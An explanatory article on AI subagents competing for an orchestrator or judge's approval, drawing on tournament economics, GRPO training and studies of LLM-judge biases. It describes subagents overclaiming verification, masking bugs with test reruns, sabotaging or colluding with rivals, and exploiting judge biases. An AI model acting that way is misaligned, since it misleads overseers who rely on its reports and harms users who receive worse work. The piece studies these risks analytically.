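# AI subagents competing for the approval of a single judge

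## Several agents, one judge: the arrangement and what it makes possible

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or running commands, and choosing its next step after each result. Developers often run several agents at once, because some tasks are too long for one agent and others have several plausible solutions. The orchestrator is the agent that hands out the work and then combines or selects the results. A subagent is an agent that does part of the task or makes one attempt at it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this design differs from simpler parallel systems in that the orchestrating model decides how to split the task, rather than a programmer fixing the split in advance.

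The judge is whatever scores, ranks or selects the subagents' work. It may be the orchestrator, a separate language model, or a reward model, which produces the scores used in reinforcement learning (training that makes a model more likely to repeat what scored well). *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) groups the ways a language model can judge into scoring one output at a time, picking the better of two outputs, and working through a checklist. A subagent's approval is the score, rank or selection it receives. Approval doesn't always match the quality of the work, and when several subagents depend on the same judge, one may gain approval at another's expense. This arrangement might lead to better work, but it might also lead subagents to inflate their reports, attack rivals or make deals with each other.

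### One bug, three subagents

Suppose an automated test of a website's logout page fails about one run in fifty, and nobody knows why. An orchestrator gives the bug to three subagents, A, B and C, each with its own copy of the code. A discovers that the site sometimes deletes the user's session before a last request has finished, and swaps the order of the two steps. A explains the cause in its report and says it could not try the fix on a slow connection. B makes the test wait half a second longer, runs it twenty times without a failure, and reports the bug as fixed and fully verified. C makes the test rerun whenever it fails, and reports that the tests are now stable. The orchestrator reads the three reports, glances at the three patches (sets of changes to the code) and merges one patch.

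B did run the test twenty times. But a bug that appears once in fifty runs has about a two in three chance of not appearing in twenty (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), so twenty passes are weak evidence of a repair. B would have needed about 150 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5 percent. B's claim of "fully verified" is therefore overclaiming, which means reporting more work or more success than there was. An orchestrator that relies on the reports may well prefer B to A, because A's honest caveat makes a sound patch look less finished.

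Coding products already offer this arrangement. *Worktrees*, a documentation page for the Cursor code editor, describes a command that runs one task on several models at once, each in a separate copy of the code. A parent agent comments on the results so that the user can pick one. Cursor says the agent will also merge parts of several results into a single change on request. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), about the company's coding tool Claude Code, calls a similar pattern a tournament: "Instead of dividing the work, have agents compete on it." The agents attempt the same task by different approaches, and a judging agent compares the results in pairs until one is left.

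Many subagents compete less openly because each has a different piece of the job. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) studies this arrangement in OpenAI's Codex, where the main agent starts each subagent with a message describing its job. The subagents work on the same files, but each keeps its own conversation and reports back when it finishes. The main agent may then send it more work. On randomly drawn programming tasks, the benefit was small. Programs built this way passed roughly 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than a lone agent's programs did, and the runs cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. The main agent still decides what to keep, so subagents can still gain its approval without an explicit contest.

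### What the judge cannot see

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a standard idea from economics to explain why the orchestrator doesn't just look at the patches and take the best one. In a principal-agent problem, a principal delegates a task to an agent that knows things the principal doesn't and may have different goals. The agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets. In the paper, the orchestrator is the principal and the subagents are the agents.

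The missing knowledge takes two forms. Hidden information, which economists call adverse selection, concerns what the agent is like before it gets the job, as when a used-car seller knows the car is bad. Hidden action, or moral hazard, concerns what the agent does afterwards, as when an employee slacks off while the boss is away. In the logout story, the orchestrator did not know beforehand which of the three subagents was careful, and it did not see B choose a longer wait instead of looking for the cause.

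For language models, Rauba and colleagues attribute the gap to three facts. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and what a subagent has read in its own window does not automatically reach the orchestrator's. Nobody can reliably determine a model's intentions from its internal parameters. And the reasoning behind a result may stay hidden, or be available only as an explanation composed afterward.

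One objection is that an orchestrator could demand to see every command, file and line of reasoning. They reply that the orchestrator's window is limited too, that models lose track of details in long texts, and that without the burden of monitoring there would be little reason to delegate. The product documentation somewhat supports them. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* recommends a subagent for a side task that would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results and logs, and the subagent returns a summary. So some of the hiding is deliberate, and users willingly accept it.

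Economics also has a remedy for hidden action, which is to pay for results. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold, rather than $500 worth, from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner slacks, so the owner sets the wage at zero and expects a profit of $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find is enough to make hard work worthwhile, and expected profit rises to about $1,433. The remedy works because the owner can see how much gold the miner finds. An orchestrator that rewards subagents for their reports is rewarding descriptions of results, so the same bonus encourages better descriptions as well as, or instead of, harder work.

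Those descriptions are often wrong even when agents aren't competing. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from developers' real sessions with coding agents to the record of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. They note that developers rarely follow each step, so an agent's report often becomes the main account of what it did.

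Ignoring the reports and reading the code does not solve the problem either. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues collected patches that six public systems had written for the same 500 bugs. For 443 of the bugs, at least one patch was correct. A language model that chose one patch per bug by reading the candidates, without running any tests, solved 396. Choosing at random would have solved about 388, so the judge gained only about 8 of the 55 additional fixes that perfect choices would have achieved, even though the systems were not competing for its approval. The result covers only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A fixed procedure that compares the patches with one another, and sometimes combines their parts, solved 426, which suggests that the patches contained much of the evidence the judge needed but failed to use.

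A judge that inspects more can do far better. Yu reports that, on a benchmark of 55 AI development tasks, an agent judge able to follow the whole course of the work disagreed with the majority verdict of human evaluators 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a judge that saw only final outputs. This counts against any claim that quality is impossible to observe in principle. But inspection takes effort, and each orchestrator has to decide how much to do, so a real judge will usually see more than the final outputs but less than the whole course of the work.

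The gap between approval and quality also changes what a subagent has reason to learn. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) argues that an agent whose success is measured by approval checks its work against a model of what its supervisor will accept. Such an agent "has learned the supervisor, not the task." Where agents supervise other agents, each layer aims at its own estimate of the layer above, and the errors add up. No experiment supports this argument, but it follows closely from the structure that Rauba and colleagues describe.

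### Four ways to gain approval

A subagent that wants the judge's approval, or acts as if it did, has four ways to get it:

1. **Better work.** It finds the real cause of the logout bug.
2. **Presentation.** It makes the work look better without making it better, for instance by a confident tone or by overclaiming.
3. **Sabotage.** It lowers a rival's work or a rival's score, by breaking the rival's patch or by running it down in front of the judge.
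4. **Collusion.** It comes to an arrangement with its rivals that raises their approval at the expense of what the judge is for, say by each praising the other's patch.

Only better work reliably serves the judge's purpose. How many of the other three are available depends on what the subagents can reach.

| Arrangement | Can a subagent see rivals' work? | Can it change that work? | Can it affect their scores? | Ways open |
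|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated parallel attempts | No | No | Only by outranking them | Better work, presentation |
| Shared workspace | Yes, in the files | Yes | Indirectly, through the files | All four |
| Open debate | Yes, once posted | No | Yes, by criticism that the judge reads | All four, with sabotage and collusion through words only |
| Agents rating one another | Yes, what they rate | No | Yes, directly | All four, with sabotage and collusion through the ratings |

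These are opportunities, which follow from access alone. Whether agents take them is a matter for experiment.

Isolating subagents from one another removes the most opportunities for sabotage and collusion. In the system that *ODSA* (2026) describes, the orchestrator's instructions state that each worker receives only the problem and its own one-line directive, with nothing about other workers or candidates. The stated reason has little to do with sabotage; two matching answers count as evidence only if the workers reached them independently. In practice, isolation can be incomplete. Coding tools commonly separate agents with Git worktrees, which are parallel working copies of one code repository. Superset, a vendor of workspaces for coding agents, points out that a change committed in one worktree is available from all the others, so subagent B could look up A's patch. Subagents that are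 copies of one model might also fall into the same behavior without communicating, so isolation makes collusion harder but does not quite rule it out.

At the other end, the Codex subagents that Lyu and colleagues studied all work on the same files, so any of them could overwrite another's work, by accident or on purpose.

Open debate lets each agent read and answer its rivals' proposals. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, by Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), every agent receives the full history of proposals before writing its next one. Claude Code has a similar arrangement in agent teams, whose members message each other directly. For bugs with an unclear cause, Anthropic suggests making the teammates adversarial, so that each investigates its own theory and tries to disprove the others'. Since the teammates are then assigned to criticize each other, it can be hard to tell honest refutation from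 sabotage by reading their messages. Teammates do not get separate worktrees, so an agent team can be both an open debate and a shared workspace.

Competing agents can also take part in the judging by rating one another. In one variant of the experiment by Ma and colleagues, each agent votes for the worst of its peers' proposals, and the group learns the result of the majority vote. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a milder practice, in which independent agents review each other's findings before anything reaches the user. It matters a good deal whether a reviewer is also competing, because only a competitor gains by marking down a rival.

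### Trouble that is not rivalry for approval

Subagents can get in each other's way without any of this. One case is competition for resources. *PatchIsland* (2026), a system that runs several bug-repairing agents in parallel, has to cope with the usage limits that model providers impose: agents that share a provider may all slow down together. Its scheduler therefore runs agents from different providers side by side. An agent that used up the quota would hurt the others exactly as much if no judge ever compared their patches. (*PatchIsland* has no AI judge at the selection step. It takes patches first come, first served, and its designers found that fast but low-quality agents then tend to dominate, so speed can displace quality without anyone flattering a judge.)

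Conflicting instructions are another case. If the orchestrator tells one subagent to keep an old function for compatibility and tells another to clean out old functions, the second will undo the first's work even though both did as they were told. Colliding edits do similar damage. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project in which agents translated physics proofs into a form that a computer can check, reports that its orchestrator gave each subagent a separate set of files because two agents editing one file produce conflicts that take a lot of work to reconcile. To the agent whose work is damaged, such a collision looks just like sabotage. A fair test is to remove the judge, or to give every agent the same score whatever it does. Rivalry for approval should then fade, while collisions and shortages should continue.

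### Why approval would matter to a subagent

Everything said about rivalry assumes that the subagent acts as if approval matters to it. This isn't obvious, because unlike a losing salesman, who loses a bonus, a subagent whose patch the orchestrator rejects usually loses nothing that anyone can identify. Ma and colleagues write the assumption as a formula, in which an agent's reward is λ₁ times its success at the task plus λ₂ times its success against the other agents. In an ordinary debate λ₂ is zero. The assumption is that something makes λ₂ larger than zero, and there are three candidates for what that is.

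The plainest reason agents compete is that they are told to. Ma and colleagues tell their agents that the discussion is a zero-sum game with only one winner, and that the loser "will be removed from the platform." An agent that competes after reading this may just be following its prompt. Such an experiment can show how agents behave when told to fight for survival, but not how they behave when an orchestrator picks one of three patches without telling them they are competing.

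A second possibility is that models imitate human rivalry. They learn from human writing, which is full of it, and might reproduce it when a situation looks like a contest. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models divide points between themselves and a peer. In one version, a model could take 5 points and leave the peer 7, or take 4 and leave the peer 1, so giving up one point turned a deficit of two into a lead of three. There were also harsher options below that. Some models sacrificed points to cut a peer's advantage, while others tried to get the highest total for themselves. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the models are now old and the prompts stated whether each model was ahead or behind, which strongly hinted at the purpose of the game.

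The third candidate is training. Reinforcement learning favors behavior that scored well, and there is direct evidence that it can produce reward-seeking, or acting to please whatever the model believes assigns the score. Rauba and colleagues cite training in answering the objection that language models are not the rational, self-interested actors of economic theory. They argue that developers train these agents to optimize an objective, so the assumption may fit them better than it fits people. This is reasonable, but a model trained toward one score need not care about the verdict of a different judge after deployment. Much of their evidence for conflicting goals also comes from simulations in which a model faced replacement, which is a more serious threat than not having its work merged.

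The orchestrator can select for overclaiming even when no subagent is trying to win. Suppose that A, B and C differ by chance in how confidently they write, and that the orchestrator tends to favor confident reports. The reports that come with the patches it merges will then contain more overclaiming than the average report.

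## How ranking turns scoring into a contest

Suppose the orchestrator in the logout story gives each patch a mark out of ten and merges the patch with the highest mark. B's patch gets an 8. The orchestrator merges it if A's patch gets a 7, but not if A's gets a 9. The orchestrator marks each patch independently, but whether it merges a patch depends on the other patches' marks, so the subagents are in a contest.

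Economists usually analyze contests with a model from *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981). Lazear and Rosen wanted to explain, among other things, why a vice president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone lower down who hopes to win it. The model concerns people who weigh effort against reward, so it applies to subagents only by analogy.

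### Two agents and one prize gap

In the original model, two workers invest in their skills when young, and luck then raises or lowers what each produces. The employer pays a larger fixed sum to whoever produced more, regardless of the margin. The same algebra applies to subagents if we replace skill with the quality of the work and luck with judge noise, the random error in the judge's scores.

Agent A does an amount of work q_A, measured in points on the judge's scale, at a cost c(q_A). Each further point costs more than the one before. The judge sees q_A and agent B's q_B, each with a separate random error added, and the agent with the higher total wins. The winner receives D more than the loser, where D is called the prize gap.

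A wins if its lead in work is larger than B's lead in luck. Let G(x) be the probability that B's error minus A's error is less than x. Then A wins with probability G(q_A − q_B), and its expected payoff is:

loser's prize + D·G(q_A − q_B) − c(q_A)

If A now does slightly more work, its chance of winning rises at the rate g(q_A − q_B), where g is the slope of G, or in statistical terms the density of the difference in noise. That improvement is worth D times as much. The extra work costs c′(q_A), the marginal cost, which is the rate at which cost rises with work. A does best to continue until the gain and the cost are equal. B faces the same calculation, and because the two have the same costs, they settle on the same amount of work, q. Neither then leads the other, so the condition becomes:

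D·g(0) = c′(q)

At this point neither agent can gain by changing its own work while the other's stays the same, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The term g(0) measures how often a contest between equals is close enough for a little more work to decide it. If g(0) is 0.1, one extra point of work raises an agent's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points.

For example, suppose the prize gap is 10, the loser gets nothing, and the difference in noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. Let doing q points of work deduct q²/2 from an agent's payoff, so that the marginal deduction is q. The height of the normal curve at its center is 1/(4√(2π)), or about 0.1, so each agent does about 10 × 0.1 = 1 point of work. Each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is about 4.5, an expected prize of 5 minus a deduction of 0.5. An agent that stopped working would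 avoid the 0.5 deduction, but its chance of winning would fall from 50 to about 40 percent, lowering its expected prize by about 1. An agent that did 2 points of work would raise its expected prize by about 1, but its deduction would rise by 1.5.

Doubling the noise to a standard deviation of 8 halves g(0), which halves the work to 0.5. Halving the prize gap to 5 also halves the work. Giving both agents an extra 100, win or lose, doesn't change how much they work, because only the gap between the prizes enters the condition. The agents are better off with the noisier judge, because they share the same prize but work less to win it. Each then has an expected payoff of almost 4.9. If neither did any work, each would expect 5, so they have a reason to agree to work less.

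A perfectly accurate judge would not necessarily get the most work out of the agents. If the standard deviation fell to 1, the condition would require about 4 points of work from each agent. That work would subtract 8 from the agent's payoff, while the prize would add only 5 on average. Either agent would do better to give up, and if one did, the other would no longer need to work so hard, so no fixed pair of work levels would be stable. Lazear and Rosen write that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor."

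### Why a judge would rank at all

Absolute scoring can motivate agents as well as ranking does. Under a piece rate, which pays a fixed amount r per point of output, an agent works until c′(q) = r. In the example, a piece rate of 1 also produces 1 point of work. Lazear and Rosen prove more generally that, for agents that care only about their average payoff, a contest with the right prize gap produces the same work as a piece rate set at the right level.

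A pass mark can do the same. Suppose the judge gives a prize to every agent that scores at least 1, so that both could win or both could lose. Each agent's result is then affected only by the noise in its own score, which has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and not by the noise in its rival's. A prize of about 7 is enough to produce the same 1 point of work. So if the judge's scale is reliable, ranking the agents only adds the rival's noise to each agent's own.

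The case for ranking depends on errors that affect everyone alike. A harsh judge, or an unusually hard bug, might take 6 points off every score. Under the pass mark, each agent's chance of success would then drop from 50 percent to about 2 percent. Ranking would give the same result as before, because both scores fall by 6. Lazear and Rosen give the example of a supervisor whose biased assessments affect all workers similarly. Each agent's own noise has a variance of 8, so the noise under ranking has a variance of 16, while under the pass mark it has a variance of 8 plus that of the shared error. Ranking is therefore less noisy when the shared error has a variance above 8.

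In *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, Green and Stokey (1983) proved a more general version for agents that dislike risk. Without a shared error, the best individual contracts are better for the employer than the best contest. If the shared error is spread out enough, the contest is better. With enough agents, a contest works as well as if the employer could observe the shared error directly, because an agent's rank in a large group is a very accurate sign of its own performance.

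Only shared errors cancel out. A judge's bias toward confident reports helps B and hurts A, so that error stays in the comparison.

Developers who rank the outputs of language models give further reasons for doing so. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge cannot easily apply one scale consistently to long reports on different subjects. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that as an agent improves, its scores bunch together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When a judge scored the same attempts repeatedly, its scores for a single attempt varied about as much as its scores for different attempts.

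*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Hao Yu, 2026) tested whether comparisons are more accurate than scores. Two versions of Google's Gemini read descriptions of a simulated spacecraft trying to land, and either scored each description from 0 to 10 or picked the better of two. The stronger version's scores put 55 percent of pairs in the right order, counting a tie as half right, while its direct comparisons got 66 percent right. The scores did worse in large part because they clustered at 0 and 9, which left half the pairs tied.

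Both methods were close to chance at picking the better of two nearly equal attempts. Evenly matched agents gain from extra work only when it decides a close result, so a judge that cannot tell a good patch from a slightly better one gives them little reason to make the slight improvement, though it may still reward a large one.

Ranking can also improve training. Yang, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to write research reports, rewarding it either for absolute scores or for its results in repeated tournaments between its own answers. After two passes through the data, the best tournament version scored 55.1 on a benchmark of research tasks, while the best absolute-score version scored 50.7. But the tournament versions ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 depending on the format, with no obvious pattern. The same model judged both the training and the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect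 that judge's approval rather than better reports. The comparison is still useful because both versions had the same judge.

Ranking makes A's payoff depend on B's work, which enters the payoff formula with a minus sign. In the example, lowering B's score by one point raises A's payoff by about 1, the same as raising A's own score by one point. Under a piece rate or a pass mark, A's payoff does not depend on B's score, so ranking gives A a reason to sabotage B that absolute scoring does not. Both ranking and absolute scoring, however, reward A for gaining a point with a better-sounding report.

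### More agents, unequal agents and gambles

With more than two agents, the judge can give a different prize for each rank. An agent that works slightly harder may overtake the agent just above it, so its incentive depends on the difference between their prizes and on how often agents at those ranks are nearly tied. In *Robust Tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2026) add up these gains over all ranks. With two agents, their condition reduces to D·g(0) = c′(q).

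Suppose first that a single winner takes the whole prize of 10, with the same costs and noise as before. Adding a third agent doesn't change how much each agent works. With ten agents, each works only about half as much, because an average agent is rarely close enough to the top for a little more work to make it the winner.

Drugov and Ryvkin then ask how to divide a fixed prize budget if the judge does not know the shape of the noise, only a limit on how spread out it is. They look for the division that secures the most work under the least favorable noise. This division gives a prize to every rank except the last, with a distinctly larger one for first place. They also calculate the most work a judge could lose by giving the whole budget to the winner instead.

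| Number of agents | Work per agent in the example, one prize of 10 | Winner's share under the robust division | Largest possible loss of work from a single prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 91% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 80% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 43% | 99% |

The last column assumes the same kind of cost as in the example and worst-case noise, so ordinary losses would be smaller. Still, an orchestrator that merges one patch out of ten is running the kind of contest most exposed to unfavorable noise. It can't merge half of the second-best patch, although it could give partial credit if it were scoring the subagents for training.

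All of this assumes equally capable agents. Suppose instead that A runs on a better model, which puts it 4 points ahead before either does any work. Each agent's work now depends on the height of the noise curve at 4 instead of at 0, and falls from 1 to about 0.6. With a lead of 8 points, it falls to about 0.13. Both agents do less because extra work is unlikely to change who wins. Lazear and Rosen, who describe abler workers as finding work less burdensome, show that a handicap for the stronger worker can restore the incentives if the employer knows which worker is stronger. This remedy is less useful to an orchestrator, because a handicap would sometimes make it merge the worse patch.

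Half of this prediction holds up among people. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) studied 4,776 professional darts matches, in which a random draw decided how unequal many of the pairings were. Weaker players threw worse against much stronger opponents, as the theory predicts. Stronger players threw slightly better against much weaker opponents, although the theory predicts they would slacken. A head start helped the weaker players without hurting the stronger ones. Brox and Goller suggest that favorites may choke under the pressure of a close match, or fear the regret of losing to someone much weaker. Neither explanation obviously applies to a language model, so the darts results are poor evidence about whether the prediction holds for subagents.

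In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers choose how hard to work but not how much risk to take. An agent that can choose its risk may prefer to gamble. If B is 4 points behind, it wins about 16 percent of the time, but switching to an erratic approach that doubles the spread of the noise difference raises that to about 31 percent, even though B's average work is no better. Ten equal agents competing for one prize all have a reason to gamble, because coming last is no worse than coming second.

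Ranking can also favor a gamble that usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. In an example from Yu, one action always scores 0. Another scores 1 nine times out of ten and −20 the tenth time, for an average of −1.1. The second action wins 90 percent of comparisons with the first, so a learner that sees only which action won will come to prefer it. A patch that makes the logout page slightly faster but occasionally deletes a user's data would be a similar gamble. The orchestrator can reject the patch if the data loss shows up before the merge, but if it shows up later, the patch will already have won.

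### Group-relative training: a contest without contact

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, is the most common way to train language models on ranked or scored attempts, and it is hard to fit into this account. GRPO has a model answer the same prompt many times, scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

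The answers are separate samples from one model, and none of them can see or affect the others, but this looks like a contest because one answer's success counts against another. If three answers score 6, 7 and 8, the middle one is average, and training leaves it alone. If the best answer had scored 10 instead, the average would be about 7.7, and the answer that scored 7 would become less likely.

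Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the rivalry mostly disappears on average. An answer that scores 7 fares worse in a strong group and better in a weak one, and over many groups the two effects cancel. This leaves the same update that absolute scores would give, but comparison with the group average reduces random variation, much as ranking removes error that all the scores share.

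The proof holds only if the average that the method subtracts from an answer's score does not depend on that answer. Separate samples meet this condition, because each can be compared with the average of the others. If the samples were subagents working in one shared folder, subagent A could break subagent B's patch, lowering the average and improving A's result without any better work from A. The subtraction would then no longer be harmless, and training could reinforce the sabotage. Group-relative scoring therefore becomes a contest in the full sense only when the agents can affect each other's work.

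Their main analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which also affects training. Zhang and colleagues point out that when all the scores are nearly equal, dividing by their tiny spread magnifies the remaining noise. In Yu's trials of the gamble between 0 and −20, training with the division led to the worse action in all 20 runs, while a version without it led to the better one. A very low score widens the spread of its group, so dividing by that spread partly reduces the penalty for it.

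Some newer methods replace the scores with ranks. *ArenaFlow* (2026) holds a knockout tournament among a model's attempts and gives the best a reward of 1, the worst 0, and the others equally spaced values in between. With four attempts, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whether the best attempt was much better than the rest or only slightly better. Under ranking, the competition among attempts does not cancel out on average. Yu proves, for a simple version of such training, that the average update raises the model's chance of beating a frozen copy of itself, an opponent that improves as the model does.

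Even so, the attempts have no separate interests. Training adjusts one set of parameters that they all share, so no attempt keeps an advantage over another. Like the isolated subagents described earlier, they can compete only through better work or better presentation. The model can learn to write patches that beat its usual patches, or reports that sound better than its usual reports, but it gets no reward for sabotaging other attempts, since the attempts never interact.

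### What effort could cost a language model

Lazear and Rosen's model depends on effort being a burden, and a language model doesn't get tired. If effort were no burden to the agents, c′(q) would be zero and the condition D·g(0) = c′(q) would have no solution. Each agent would do as much as it could, regardless of the prize gap or the noise.

But in the theory of contests, as Green and Stokey explain, a unit of effort is whatever causes the agent a unit of disutility, which need not be fatigue. For a subagent, the equivalent would be anything that makes it stop short of the best work it could do.

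The need to save tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, may discourage an agent from testing its patch. Zhou and colleagues mention training methods that reward correct answers but also favor short reasoning, so a model trained this way learns to avoid length. A fixed token limit can discourage testing even if the model has not learned to prefer short reasoning, because tokens used for testing are no longer available for improving the patch or polishing the report. Time pressure can have the same effect. Under the first-come, first-served rule of *PatchIsland*, an agent that ran 150 tests instead of 20 might lose to a faster rival.

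Trained habits may be the closest match to a contestant's cost. In the training objective that Zhang and colleagues use, the model's payoff is its reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model's behavior, just as a contestant's payoff is the prize minus a cost. A model that habitually stops once the tests pass will learn to look for the underlying cause only if the judge's approval is worth more than the penalty.

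That cost arises during training, though, not while the subagent is working on the bug. Lazear and Rosen's workers likewise invest in their skills early in life, before they know whom they will compete against. By analogy, the model would do its work in training, and the subagent that later runs would mostly do what it had learned. A prize gap announced in a prompt might then have little effect. Enlarging the gap in training might not help either. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so doubling every difference between them leaves the result unchanged.

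A fairly easy experiment could test whether the theory describes deployed subagents. It would vary the stated prize gap and the judge's noise separately, and measure how many tokens the subagents use and how good their patches are. If work has a downside for the subagents and they act on the prize, token use and patch quality should both rise with the gap and fall with the noise. Even if neither changed, the prize might still affect how the subagents divide their effort between the patch and the report.

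## What an AI judge rewards besides quality

Polishing a report helps a subagent only if the judge rewards polish. A language model acting as a judge receives a prompt with the task, the criteria and one or more pieces of work, and returns a score or a choice. For the logout bug, the orchestrator could score each patch out of ten, compare A with B and then the better one with C, or rank all three.

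How a judge evaluates answers affects how well it picks the best one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated moderately with the reference scores (0.47), but picking the highest-scored answer captured only 21 percent of the improvement that perfect picks would have made over random ones. The scores reflected which prompts tended to get good answers, which raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose among four answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and two-thirds of the pairs were tied. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, comparing them directly raised the share captured from 21 to 61 percent.

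Judges have more trouble picking the best answer from a longer list. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges did worse at picking a research agent's verified run out of a group with four to seven flawed ones than at telling it from a single flawed one. Some of this drop would occur even if judges compared each pair equally well, because the right answer has to beat every rival. A judge that gets each pair right 90 percent of the time would get five independent comparisons all right only 59 percent of the time.

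Some of a judge's errors are judge noise, which favors no particular subagent. Others are biases, which are consistent preferences for some feature other than quality. Biases matter more here because a subagent can learn, or be trained, to supply that feature.

### Order and length

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that verdicts were influenced by the order of the answers, their length and whether the judge had written them. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes measured the effects of order and length in 21 judges released up to April 2026. Each judge compared pairs of answers in both orders. A judge with no position bias would choose the first answer shown half the time. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased, differed from that by 19 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8, and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than half a point. Qwen also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when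 asked again, so repeating a judgment does not reveal the bias.

A judge's position bias on one task doesn't reliably predict its bias on another. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of only 4 points in Claude Haiku 4.5. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found 908 cases in which swapping the order affected its verdict. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those cases, and whichever came first both times in only one. A subagent usually can't choose its place in the prompt, but if the orchestrator lists reports in the order they arrive, finishing early or late could give it an advantage.

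Length seems to matter much less than it used to. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers for all 21 judges. But they used a single prompt and turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it. They also didn't control for quality, so they could have missed a preference for length if the longer answers tended to be worse. Still, padding a report is probably a poor way to win a current judge's approval.

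### Familiar text and familiar names

A judge might also favor work from its own family of models. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers deserve to win often, whichever model judges them. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models compare answers from those families, and collected 9,312 verdicts. They checked whether each family's answers won more support from its own judge than from the other three. All four families' answers did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Answers from Yi, the weakest family, won 49.7 percent support from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the others. Comparing only the Yi judge's treatment of Yi's answers with its treatment of other families' answers would have made it look unbiased, because the weakness of Yi's answers hid the favoritism.

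Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. The judges could predict that text more easily, word by word, and the family effect shrank by 61 percent when Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model. The researchers don't claim that predictability caused the preference.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no such preference when there was no prose to recognize. Ten recent models repeatedly picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated all the selections on a 7-point scale without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the study adjusted for quality and each judge's harshness, and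 excluded two judges that hardly varied their ratings. The two studies are compatible if judges prefer familiar wording, although the studies also differ in models and tasks.

Authorship labels have a clearer effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges whose work they were rating, sometimes falsely. A selection scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, when it was labeled as the judge's own than when it was labeled as another language model's, regardless of who had made it. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text.

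If all three subagents are copies of the same model, a judge's preference for familiar text gives none of them an edge, but it could decide the result of a command like Cursor's, which runs different models on one task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. An orchestrator may therefore accept a false diagnosis from a subagent running on the same model.

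### Scores and answers shown alongside

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges by having them score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score, which was really a random number below 4. The note lowered the average scores of seven of the eight judges. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell the most, by 0.7 points, which cut its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points with a pass mark of 4. The effect was much weaker for code review, at about 0.05 points on average. Because the note contained more than the score, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop the score alone caused. But an orchestrator that sends back a subagent's first patch and keeps the old score in its context may well underrate the second patch.

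An orchestrator often reads its subagents' reports side by side. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested how this affects ratings. A language model answered a factual question in one to three sentences, then answered again after reading statements from six named people. The six all supported the correct answer, all supported the same wrong answer, or were evenly split. Judges rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once on its own and once with the six statements in view. The answer was identical both times, so any consistent difference in ratings came from the judge. The experiment covered 1,500 questions from three benchmarks. Four small open models served as both agents and judges, and two OpenAI models judged some of the answers.

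Peers' statements changed the model's answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic classifier put support for the wrong answer at 14 percent when the model answered again without peers. Support was 33 percent when the model saw statements from six wrong peers, and 9 percent when it saw statements from six correct ones.

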